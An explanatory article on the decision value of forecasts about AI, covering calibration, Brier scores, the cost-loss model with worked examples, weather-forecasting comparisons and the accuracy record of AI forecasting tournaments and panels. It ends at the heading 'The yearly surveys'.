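# Are predictions about AI useful? What forecasts add to decisions

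## What is a prediction about AI, and what can it be used for?

A prediction about artificial intelligence is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do, when they will be able to do it, or how that will affect people. Predictions come from researchers, companies, survey panels and betting markets. Many are too vague to check, such as the claim that AI will soon transform medicine. A forecast is a prediction about a future event that is defined clearly enough to check, usually with a probability attached.

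People disagree about whether AI predictions help with decisions. In the online post *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development*, a computer science student due to graduate in 2028 cited two forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work). Traders on Manifold, a prediction market, put the chance of AGI before 2028 at about 48%. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, had a median estimate of 2030. With those numbers in mind, the student was thinking of dropping out, or at least changing majors. But a forecaster who ranked first on Manifold for about a year now calls forecasting "mainly just a game".

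A forecast is useful when it helps someone make a better choice than they would have made without it. The Manifold price clearly influenced the student, but whether it helped depends on whether leaving college would turn out better than staying, and a probability of AGI isn't enough to determine that.

### Five kinds of prediction

Forecasts of benchmarks and capabilities are the easiest to check. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and one of the most watched comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked a standing panel how long the best time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year.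 The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level, and they are best given as probabilities spread over years. The same panel considered AGI under a demanding definition: a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance of it coming before 2039 and a 25% chance of it coming after 2065. Superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, said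 2047. Because these years assume that the panel will agree before 2100, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is below 50%. Multiplying their two medians gives about 40%.

Other timelines are for different events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines an "Automated Coder" in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* as an AI for which the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. Jack Clark of Anthropic has argued for a 60% chance that AI research is automated by the end of 2028, a figure that Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, discussed with Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026. Predicted dates therefore range from 2028 to 2050 partly because people are predicting different events. Individual forecasters also change their estimates. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, the AI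 Futures researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

A forecast of AI's adoption or economic effect has to cover what employers, customers and governments will do with the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 but US growth of only 2.5% a year, against about 2.0% in the usual medium-run projections. Economists also gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" world, in which AI by 2030 can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. In that world, they expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 59.1% by 2030. This labour force estimate is a conditional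 forecast, which is a prediction of what will follow if something else happens first.

Predictions about catastrophe give probabilities for events ranging from a large epidemic to human extinction. In a study that the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) announced in July, 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters judged that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Such a multiplier is hard to act on without knowing the baseline risk, because a fivefold increase from one in ten thousand calls for a very different budget than a fivefold increase from one in fifty.

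Scenarios are detailed accounts of one way the future could go. The best known is *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, which followed it in 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*. A scenario need not describe the most likely future, and each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. Parts of it may still be checkable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task lengths implied by *AI 2027* with data from OpenAI and Google on real work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's task lengths were more than a hundred times as long as those in the company data.

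### Marking a probability

If Clark gives a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028 and it isn't, he has not been refuted, because he allowed a 40% chance of that outcome. A single probability is difficult to verify, according to the forecast-checking guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre. We can instead verify a set of probabilities. The first test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match the frequencies of events. For example, about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen.

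The usual overall mark is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. For N forecasts it is

(1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and lower is better. Take someone who gives 70% to each of ten events, seven of which happen. Each of the seven costs (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and each of the other three costs (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The average is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21.

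This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but scores only slightly better than someone who answers 50% to everything and so always scores 0.25. To do much better, the forecaster would have to tell the seven events that happened from the three that didn't, moving some answers towards 100% and others towards 0%. As examples of good scores, *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on one public leaderboard in October 2025.

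A score also has to be compared with a reference, and the natural choice is the base rate, which is how often events of this kind happen. In the example the base rate was 70%, so anyone who knew it could have predicted 70% all ten times and scored 0.21 without any insight into the individual events. Meteorologists credit a forecaster with skill only for improving on such a reference.

There is no base rate for the arrival of AGI because there are no earlier instances to count. A second difficulty for AI forecasts is that the Brier score barely distinguishes good forecasters from bad ones when events are rare. Suppose one expert gives a certain disaster a 1% chance each year and another gives it 5%. In each year without the disaster, the first scores 0.0001 and the second 0.0025. Their estimates differ by a factor of five, but decades might pass without the disaster before anyone could tell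 from their records whose was closer.

### Three senses of "good"

Much of the argument about AI predictions depends on a distinction from weather forecasting. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) separates three things that people confuse. Consistency is how well a forecast matches what the forecaster thinks, quality is how well it matches what happens, and value is how much decision-makers benefit from using it.

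A forecast can be accurate without being useful, or useful despite being less accurate than an alternative, and one old case shows both. In the spring of 1884, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reports that 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

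Gilbert's imaginary forecaster is accurate but worthless, because he never warns anyone. Finley made more errors, but his warnings were informative. Of his 100 tornado forecasts, 72 were false alarms, and he missed 23 of the 51 occasions on which tornadoes came. Those 51 were out of 2,803 occasions, a base rate of 1.8%. After a warning from Finley the chance of a tornado was 28%, and after an all-clear it was under 1%. A household that could easily take shelter would have done well to listen to him, while a business that had to close for the day at great expense might have done well to ignore him. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's statement that "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value." The value of a forecast like Finley's depends on what the user stands to lose and how difficult or expensive protection is.

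Someone who predicts that next year's best AI model will outscore this year's is like Gilbert's forecaster. The prediction is close to certain, but hardly anyone's plans depend on it.

Consistency matters because forecasters have reasons to shade their numbers. According to CAWCR's guide, deliberately forecasting a rare event too often may be justified when a miss would do serious harm, as with fog at an airport. But users with less at stake then receive a distorted number. Forecasters can avoid this by giving an honest probability and letting each user decide how much risk to bear. Other reasons are commercial. In Landymore's article *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus calls AGI within five years extremely unlikely and talk of it "marketing hype". His first claim is about the quality of the forecast, which can be checked against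 what happens. His second is about consistency, which a tally of hits and misses can't settle, because whether a forecast comes true doesn't show whether the forecaster believed it.

### What people do with predictions

The simplest use of a prediction is to choose an action. In the interview with Qureshi, Todd considers career advice under three timelines, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. 80,000 Hours' guide *Why AGI could be here soon* moves from the case for AGI by 2030 to concrete steps for changing jobs. Predictions can guide policy in the same way. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that, if AI progresses rapidly, a job retraining programme would raise labour force participation by one percentage point. A government can use that estimate directly when deciding whether to fund the programme.

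People who have to make a choice can't really avoid predicting. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports a poll in which 14% of US college students had thought "a great deal" about changing their field of study because of AI, and another 33% "a fair amount". Most of them presumably consulted no prediction market or forecasting panel, but even a student who keeps the same major is relying on a guess about the future. The practical comparison is therefore between a published forecast and the guess people would make without it.

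A forecast can also help people track a risk. If they write down what they expect and by when, and it happens sooner, they know that their picture of the danger is out of date. In the epidemic study, most experts had said that AI would not cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025.

Readers can hold forecasters to account when forecasts include numbers and dates. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast that by December the best AI agents would complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March one model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead. She also doubted that METR, where she now works, could build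 new tasks able to measure the best agents through the end of the year. In November her colleagues Kinniment, Shetty et al. (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Readers can still hold Cotra to both of her numbers, but it may be difficult to settle which was nearer.

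Forecasts can expose disagreement, or show that it lies somewhere other than people thought. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey for this purpose, asking eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how much AI would speed up progress under several hypothetical conditions. Conditional questions are good for locating disagreement. If two people agree on what would happen if AI could do research but disagree on whether it will be able to, they know what they need to argue about. In the economic survey, economists and AI experts scarcely differed about the technology, giving moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 a combined probability of 61% and 62% respectively. The economic effect of rapid progress is much less settled. Economists' ranges for annual US growth in 2050 under rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%.

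Predictions can also be used to persuade, which need not be dishonest. METR's chart of time horizons records measurements, and many readers extend it into the future by eye. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, who says that many people first met the argument that AI matters a great deal through this benchmark. Someone who wants to persuade will naturally pick the most striking chart, so readers have reason to ask what the other charts look like.

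People also forecast for fun. They enjoy keeping score, competing and being right. A forecast made for fun can still serve the other purposes, because other people can use it. Manifold's traders may have bet on AGI before 2028 for fun, but the student took the resulting probability as a reason to leave college, a campaigner could quote it in a speech, and at the end of 2027 anyone will be able to check it against what happened.

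## How do you work out what a forecast is worth to a decision?

The student who read Manifold's 48% could have used it only if a different number would have changed their choice. If someone will stay in college whether the chance of AGI before 2028 is 5% or 95%, the forecast is worth nothing to that decision. Decision theorists measure this worth as the value of information, which is the result a person can expect when deciding with the information minus the result they can expect without it.

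To calculate it, list the forecasts that might arrive and find the best choice after each one. Average the expected results, weighting each by the chance that this forecast arrives, and subtract the expected result of the best choice with no forecast:

value of information = Σ P(f) × (best expected result after forecast f) − (best expected result with no forecast)

If the same choice is best after every possible forecast, the two terms are equal and the value is zero, no matter how accurate the forecaster is. The value can't be negative for someone who uses the forecast sensibly, because they can always ignore it.

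*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to public health. In its example, an authority will adopt a policy against air pollution from traffic if it expects the policy to prevent more than a certain number of strokes. The authority doesn't know exactly how pollution affects the risk of stroke, so it may choose wrongly. The expected value of perfect information is the amount the authority would gain on average from removing all such doubt, and no study can be worth more than that. A real study removes some of the doubt, and is worth paying for if its expected value exceeds its cost. Jackson and colleagues also multiply the benefit per person by the number of people the decision will affect. By the same reasoning, a free AI forecast that helps each of a million readers slightly could be worth more than a report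 that helps one company a great deal.

Some research on AI forecasting uses "value of information" to mean how far an answer would move people's beliefs. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three top forecasters, and used the interviews to write 75 questions about events that might precede an AI catastrophe. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) used price movements on the prediction market Polymarket to measure something similar for questions written by language models. When they gave other models the answers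 to the best model's questions, the average Brier score on the larger questions improved from 0.198 to 0.176.

These measures can help people decide what to watch, but even a large change in belief may not change any decision. A person who would act at any probability above 10% gains nothing on that decision by moving from 30% to 80%. To value a forecast, we need to know the probability at which the user would change their decision.

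### When to act on a probability

Meteorologists have a simple model for finding that point. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* explains it for users of forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and traces it to the early twentieth century. In the model, a user faces a harmful event, such as ice on a road. Protecting against it costs C, whether or not it happens. Without protection, the user loses L if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't.

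Suppose the probability of the event is p. Going unprotected then costs pL on average, while protection costs C for certain. Protection is cheaper when C < pL, which is the same as

p > C/L

The fraction C/L is the user's cost-loss ratio. Someone who can prevent a £100,000 loss for £10,000 has a ratio of 0.1 and should act whenever the probability is above 10%, even if the event is unlikely. If protection costs £70,000, even a 60% chance isn't enough to justify buying it. So two people can accept the same forecast and be right to do opposite things, as with the household and the business that heard Finley's tornado warnings.

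The model also gives a way to grade a forecaster over many occasions. A user who knows only the base rate b has to do the same thing every time, either always protecting, at C per occasion, or never protecting, at an average of bL. The cheaper of these is the expense using the base rate. A user with perfect foresight would protect only when the event was coming and would spend bC on average. Someone who follows a real forecaster pays C after each warning and L for each event that the forecaster misses. Richardson defines the relative value of the forecasts as

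V = (expense using the base rate − expense using the forecast) / (expense using the base rate − expense with perfect foresight)

V is the saving from the forecast divided by the value of perfect information. A perfect forecast has a V of 1, and a forecast that saves nothing compared with the base rate has a V of 0.

V depends on two facts about the forecaster. The hit rate H is the share of events that came with a warning. The false-alarm rate F is the share of uneventful occasions on which the forecaster warned anyway, which is different from the share of warnings that prove false. Finley's false-alarm rate was under 3%, although most of his warnings were false, because there were so many days without tornadoes. Writing α for C/L, the formula becomes

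V = [min(α, b) − F(1 − b)α + Hb(1 − α) − b] / [min(α, b) − bα]

### One forecaster and four users

The following example is invented. Websites use puzzles to keep out automated accounts, and in one month out of five a new AI tool gets past the puzzles. In those months, a website loses £100,000 to fake accounts unless it pays staff to check the month's new accounts by hand. Four websites face this loss, but checking costs them £5,000, £10,000, £20,000 and £60,000 a month respectively.

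At the start of each month, a forecaster predicts whether the puzzles will fail. They fail in 20 of 100 months. The forecaster's hit rate is 70%, so 14 of the failures are predicted and six are missed. The false-alarm rate is 20%, so the forecaster also warns in 16 of the 80 months without a failure, which brings the total to 30 warnings.

Take the website that pays £20,000. Checking every month would cost 100 × £20,000 = £2 million, and never checking would cost 20 × £100,000, also £2 million. Following the forecaster costs 30 × £20,000 for the warnings plus 6 × £100,000 for the misses, or £1.2 million. Perfect foresight would cost 20 × £20,000 = £0.4 million. V is therefore (2 − 1.2) / (2 − 0.4) = 0.5. The same calculation for all four gives:

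| Cost of checking | C/L | Using the base rate | Using the forecast | Perfect foresight | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 0.05 | £0.50m (always check) | £0.75m | £0.10m | −0.625 |
| £10,000 | 0.1 | £1.00m (always check) | £0.90m | £0.20m | 0.125 |
| £20,000 | 0.2 | £2.00m (either) | £1.20m | £0.40m | 0.5 |
| £60,000 | 0.6 | £2.00m (never check) | £2.40m | £1.20m | −0.5 |

Following the forecasts saves the third website £8,000 a month, so it should be willing to pay up to that much for them. The second website saves £1,000 a month, and the other two lose money. Checking is so cheap for the first website that it should check every month, and the six misses cost it more than it saves by skipping checks in the other months. For the fourth, checking is so expensive that the 16 false alarms cost more than the 14 correct warnings save.

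The forecaster's record sets the limits of the useful range. The chance of failure is 14/30, or 47%, after a warning and 6/70, or about 9%, after an all-clear. A website with a ratio between 0.09 and 0.47 should check after a warning but not after an all-clear, so the forecast changes what it does. Below 0.09 it should always check, and above 0.47 it should never check. V is negative for a user outside this range who follows the forecaster anyway. Palmer and Richardson recommend that such a user go back to the base rate, which raises V to zero.

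Like Finley, this forecaster is right less often than someone who never gives a warning: in 78 months out of 100, against 80.

Both of the websites that lost money could gain if the forecaster gave probabilities. Suppose the 30 warnings consist of ten months with an 80% chance of failure and 20 months with a 30% chance, while the 70 all-clears consist of 20 months at 20% and 50 months at 4%. These probabilities are calibrated and imply the same 20 failures. The website with a ratio of 0.6 now checks only in the ten months at 80%. It spends £600,000 on checking and loses £1.2 million in the other 12 failures, so its total expense is £1.8 million instead of £2 million. The website with a ratio of 0.05 stops checking only in the 50 months at 4%, and its total expense falls from £500,000 to £450,000. The forecaster knows no more than before, but each website can now choose its own threshold for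 checking.

### What weather forecasts are worth to their users

Richardson found the same pattern in ECMWF forecasts of at least a millimetre of rain, made five days ahead for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in winter 2001–02. A single yes-or-no forecast gave users with cost-loss ratios near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast. Users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value from it. Probabilities from a set of 50 slightly different forecasts helped a much wider range of users.

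Newer forecasting systems show a similar gap. For unusually warm weather one day ahead, *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that a single forecast had value for ratios from 0.06 to 0.56, and a probability forecast for ratios from 0.01 to 0.71.

*The Quality and Value of Road Weather Forecasts* (Thornes, 2002) examines the Met Office's frost forecasts for one site on the M62 motorway in northern England. It covers the 77 nights in the winter of 1995–96 when the road surface fell to 5°C or below. Frost formed on 33 of those nights. The forecasters predicted 29 of the frosts, missed the other four and gave six false alarms. They were right on 87% of these nights, just above the 86% target in British guidance.

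Thornes put the cost of salting the roads for a night at £20,000 and the loss from leaving icy roads unsalted at £160,000, a ratio of 0.125. Salting on all 77 nights would have cost £1.54 million. Following the forecasts cost £1.34 million, and perfect foresight would have cost £0.66 million. V was therefore (1.54 − 1.34) / (1.54 − 0.66), or 0.23. The forecasts were right seven times out of eight but achieved less than a quarter of the possible saving, because the four misses, at £160,000 each, cost as much as salting on 32 nights.

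The result depends heavily on the estimate of the loss. Frost still came on four of the 42 nights when none was forecast, or 9.5%, not far below the highway authority's ratio of 12.5%. If the loss had been £220,000 instead of £160,000, the ratio would have been 9.1%, and the authority would have done better to ignore the forecasts and salt every night.

V also depends on what the user would have done without the forecast. Thornes calculated that counting all 151 nights of the winter would have raised V from 0.23 to 0.71. The forecasts and their errors would be the same, but the comparison would be with an authority that salts its roads even on warm nights. An AI forecast will also look very useful if it is compared with a foolish alternative.

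Richardson collected cost-loss ratios from other trades. Raisin growers deciding whether to protect drying fruit had a ratio of 0.03, orchard owners 0.02 to 0.05, and airlines deciding how much fuel to load 0.01 to 0.12. Few such figures exist, and it's hard to calculate a total benefit from them. Stewart, Pielke and Nath (2001), in *Understanding user decision making and value of improved precipitation forecasts*, tried to estimate what better forecasts would be worth to surface transport in the north-eastern United States, but report that they did not succeed. A review of 175 journal articles, *The economic value of weather forecasts*, found that most studies rely on theoretical models and that estimates differ by several orders of magnitude even within one part of an industry. Estimates are this imprecise even though weather forecasters have daily events and long records, so we shouldn't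 expect a more exact figure for AI forecasts.

### From accuracy scores to value

Forecasting leaderboards report the Brier score rather than V because nobody knows the costs and losses of everyone who might use a forecast. But the Brier score has an exact meaning in the cost-loss model. Suppose users' cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each user stands to lose the same amount, counted as 1. If a forecaster gives probability p, only users with ratios below p protect.

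If the event happens, the users who protected made the right choice. A user with a ratio α above p didn't protect and loses 1, which is 1 − α more than protection would have cost. Adding this up over all ratios from p to 1 gives (1 − p)²/2. If the event doesn't happen, each user with a ratio α below p has wasted α, and adding this up from 0 to p gives p²/2. Both totals equal (p − o)²/2, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The squared error in the Brier score is therefore twice the average amount these users lose by not knowing the future.

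The Brier skill score is the proportional improvement in the Brier score over someone who always forecasts the base rate, so it equals the share of the possible savings that the whole crowd obtains. The invented forecaster who gave four different probabilities has a Brier score of 0.109. Always forecasting the base rate would score 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the skill score is 0.32. An evenly spread crowd would therefore get 32% of the savings that perfect foresight would bring.

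The equality fails when users aren't spread evenly, because the score then gives weight to ratios that hardly anyone has. All the real ratios that Richardson lists are at or below 0.125, and in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* he expects low ratios to be especially common where an event could cause very large losses. For heavy rain, which had a base rate of 2%, the ECMWF probabilities had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, yet the users who benefited most got about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast.

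But a low ratio doesn't guarantee that forecasts will help. For rain, wind and air pressure, *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) found little value for ratios below 0.01. At those ratios, protection is very cheap compared with the loss it prevents, so a forecast can save money only if it sometimes puts the probability of the loss below 1% and is reliable when it does. The same is true of precautions against an AI catastrophe, if they are cheap enough.

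On the leaderboard mentioned earlier, superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. Half the difference is 0.01, so if users' ratios are evenly spread and each user stands to lose £100,000, the superforecasters' forecasts would be worth about £1,000 more per decision. If all users have a ratio of 0.05, the benefit can't be worked out from the average scores. It could be much larger or smaller, and GPT-4.5's forecasts might even be more useful.

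Such reversals do occur. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared a machine-learning weather model with ECMWF's conventional one. The two scored about equally on the standard measure of accuracy for temperature 15 days ahead. Raeth and Ludwig then simulated growers deciding whether to protect plants from frost. Using the machine-learning model reduced costs by up to 15% for hardy plants, which die only in severe cold, but raised them by up to 11% for plants that die in milder cold. They invented their cost functions because they couldn't find a real one published for any weather decision. They suggest that businesses and governments may keep such figures private.

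Olivetti, Messori and colleagues found something similar in *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes*, which compared forecasting systems for cities. In parts of southern Europe, the better system for users in the same city depended on how much protection cost them. ECMWF's physics-based system was better for users with cheap protection because it predicted more of the events, while its AI system was better for those with expensive protection because it gave fewer false alarms.

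### Where the model strains for AI

Roads freeze many times a winter, but some of the most important AI events would happen only once. The rule for acting still works, because comparing C with pL doesn't require the event to repeat. V is harder to use because it depends on hit rates and false-alarm rates, which are frequencies, and no one has a record of forecasting the arrival of AGI. A user can guess these rates instead ("if it were coming, this panel would probably have said so"), but V then measures the user's trust in the panel. The best basis for that trust is the panel's record on other questions, which may not show how well it forecasts AGI.

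Even a long record can overstate a forecast's value to users. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) says that its values are the highest among the thresholds it tested, chosen after the outcomes were known. A user has to choose a threshold beforehand. According to CAWCR's *Cost/loss model and the relative value*, the actual value may be lower if conditions change or if the user chose the threshold from too few past cases. Both are likely with AI. Cotra's January forecast looked much too low to her by March, and there are few past cases of anything on that scale.

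Using the model also requires a number for the loss. Palmer and Richardson accept this even where the loss includes human suffering. Health economists routinely set such numbers. Jackson and colleagues note that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence judges treatments against a price of roughly £20,000 to £30,000 for each year of life in good health. People who reject any such price can use a method Richardson describes, which replaces money with preferences. An analyst asks the decision-maker to compare paying for protection with running some chance of the worst outcome, and varies the chance until the decision-maker has no preference between the two. That chance is the decision-maker's threshold. A hospital director who would pay for backup systems to avoid a 3% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack shutting the wards, but not to avoid a 2% chance, has a threshold between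 2% and 3%. Cautious people will have lower thresholds than their financial costs and losses imply.

This makes the calculation possible, but not precise. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) estimates how much an electricity company could afford to spend on sending out repair crews before a storm. The estimate is $1,546 per county per day under the paper's central assumptions, and $15,457 if power cuts do more economic damage and early crews speed up repairs more. If the value of a storm forecast can change tenfold with such assumptions, the value of an AI forecast could easily depend more on assumptions about the harm from AI than on the forecast's accuracy.

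Protection is also often partial. Richardson's general version of the model accounts for this by dividing C by the part of the loss that protection would prevent. Suppose a measure against a £100,000 loss costs a company £10,000. The threshold is 10% if the measure prevents all of the loss and 20% if it prevents half. If it prevents only a tenth, the threshold is 100%, and the company would gain nothing by buying it even if the event were certain. So even when disruption from AI is very likely, a retraining programme is justified only if it recovers enough of what people would otherwise lose.

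The basic model treats each occasion separately, with the same costs every time. Olivetti and colleagues allow for losses that compound when one event follows another, and for users who stop trusting a forecaster after repeated false alarms. Either effect can change which forecasting system is best. A false early warning about AI may lead people to ignore the next one, and V leaves out that harm.

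The most serious omission for AI may be the losses caused by waiting. Forecasts generally improve as an event gets closer. In the study of power cuts, the highest V for any user was 0.377 one day ahead and 0.302 five days ahead. But protection can become more expensive or even impossible during the wait. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs*, which is about testing chemicals for toxicity, therefore counts how long a test takes as well as its price. It separately calculates what perfect information would be worth if it arrived immediately.

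Suppose an organisation faces a 20% chance of losing £100,000 to an AI-related event next year. It can buy protection now for £10,000, or wait for a forecast and buy protection later, if needed, at a higher price. If the forecast will be perfect, there is only a 20% chance that the organisation will have to pay the higher price. Waiting is then cheaper on average as long as that price is below £50,000, five times today's price.

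Suppose instead that the later forecast is only as good as the yes-or-no forecaster in the website example. The organisation will get a warning 30% of the time and suffer an unpredicted loss 6% of the time. If it waits, it should expect to spend 0.3 times the later price of protection, plus £6,000 for unpredicted losses. That total is less than the £10,000 price of buying now only if the later price is under about £13,300. If the price will rise by more than a third, the organisation should buy protection now, even though a useful forecast is coming.

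## How accurate have predictions about AI been?

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Twenty years later they were still far from being able to. Since 2022, forecasters have more often underestimated AI, at least when predicting how well it would score on tests. Their record of predicting AI's effects is shorter and includes both overestimates and underestimates.

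A forecasting record is hard to judge if the predictions came without probabilities. The State of AI Report's *Predictions index* gives the publication's own marks for 59 predictions made since 2018. It counts 53% of them as hits, or 66% with partial credit. One hit was the prediction that the chip company Nvidia would not complete its purchase of Arm. This hit rate would be poor if the predictions were safe but impressive if they were bold, and readers can't tell which from the rate alone.

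### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers encouraged them to forecast accurately and to write explanations that would improve other people's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that neither group had persuaded the other much after four months of discussion.

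Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
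| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters estimated how far AI would advance on four measures. Superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters, who were chosen for their records on other subjects, underestimated it more.

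The participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they actually did. Adjusting every technology forecast towards faster progress would therefore have corrected the errors about AI but made the ones about climate technology worse.

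Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's answers greatly improved accuracy, but not enough to beat the trend rule. Users can extend a trend without a panel, so a panel's forecast is valuable only for what it adds to the trend.

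### How much four questions can show

The more closely the four outcomes in the table are connected, the weaker the evidence they provide that the experts understood AI much better than the superforecasters did.

If the four events were independent, like separate coin tosses, the chance of all four happening would be the product of their probabilities. The superforecasters' probabilities give 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 3 in 100,000, while the experts' give about 1 in 500. The outcome would therefore be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', which would be powerful evidence for the experts' view.

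But all four outcomes depended heavily on how fast language models improved. At the other extreme, suppose that if AI reaches the olympiad standard, it also reaches the other three scores. The chance of all four is then the chance of the olympiad result, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts, which makes the outcome less than four times as likely on the experts' view. The true ratio is somewhere between 4 and 65, probably well below 65. The four questions are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, because one correct view or lucky guess about the pace of language models could produce a run of good answers.

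The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy in the tournament with their estimates of various risks by 2100, including human extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, so the short-run scores were almost no help in choosing between the optimists and the pessimists.

### The expert panel

The institute later set up a standing panel that has surveyed computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public every month since June 2025 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Because the panel repeats some questions, researchers can see how opinions change as well as how far off they were.

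The clearest error so far in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey is about METR's time horizons. Experts predicted that the record would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, while superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours and the public predicted 3 hours. METR reported 3.1 hours only 18 days after the survey opened, with more than seven months of the year left.

The experts' forecast works out to the horizon doubling about every seven months. METR had found the same pace for 2019 to 2025, as *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains. Whether or not the experts calculated it this way, their forecast matched the old trend, but the trend had become steeper.

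The panel's forecasts of when AI will reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success may also prove too late. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public in 2037. Kinniment and colleagues found in their November report that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would have grown from 3.1 hours in May to eight hours by about October 2026.

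Panel members have been raising their expectations. In 2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly moved. One rise isn't evidence of a mistake, since forecasts should change with new information. But if the averages keep rising with each survey, the panel's forecasts are probably too low.

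### The yearly surveys

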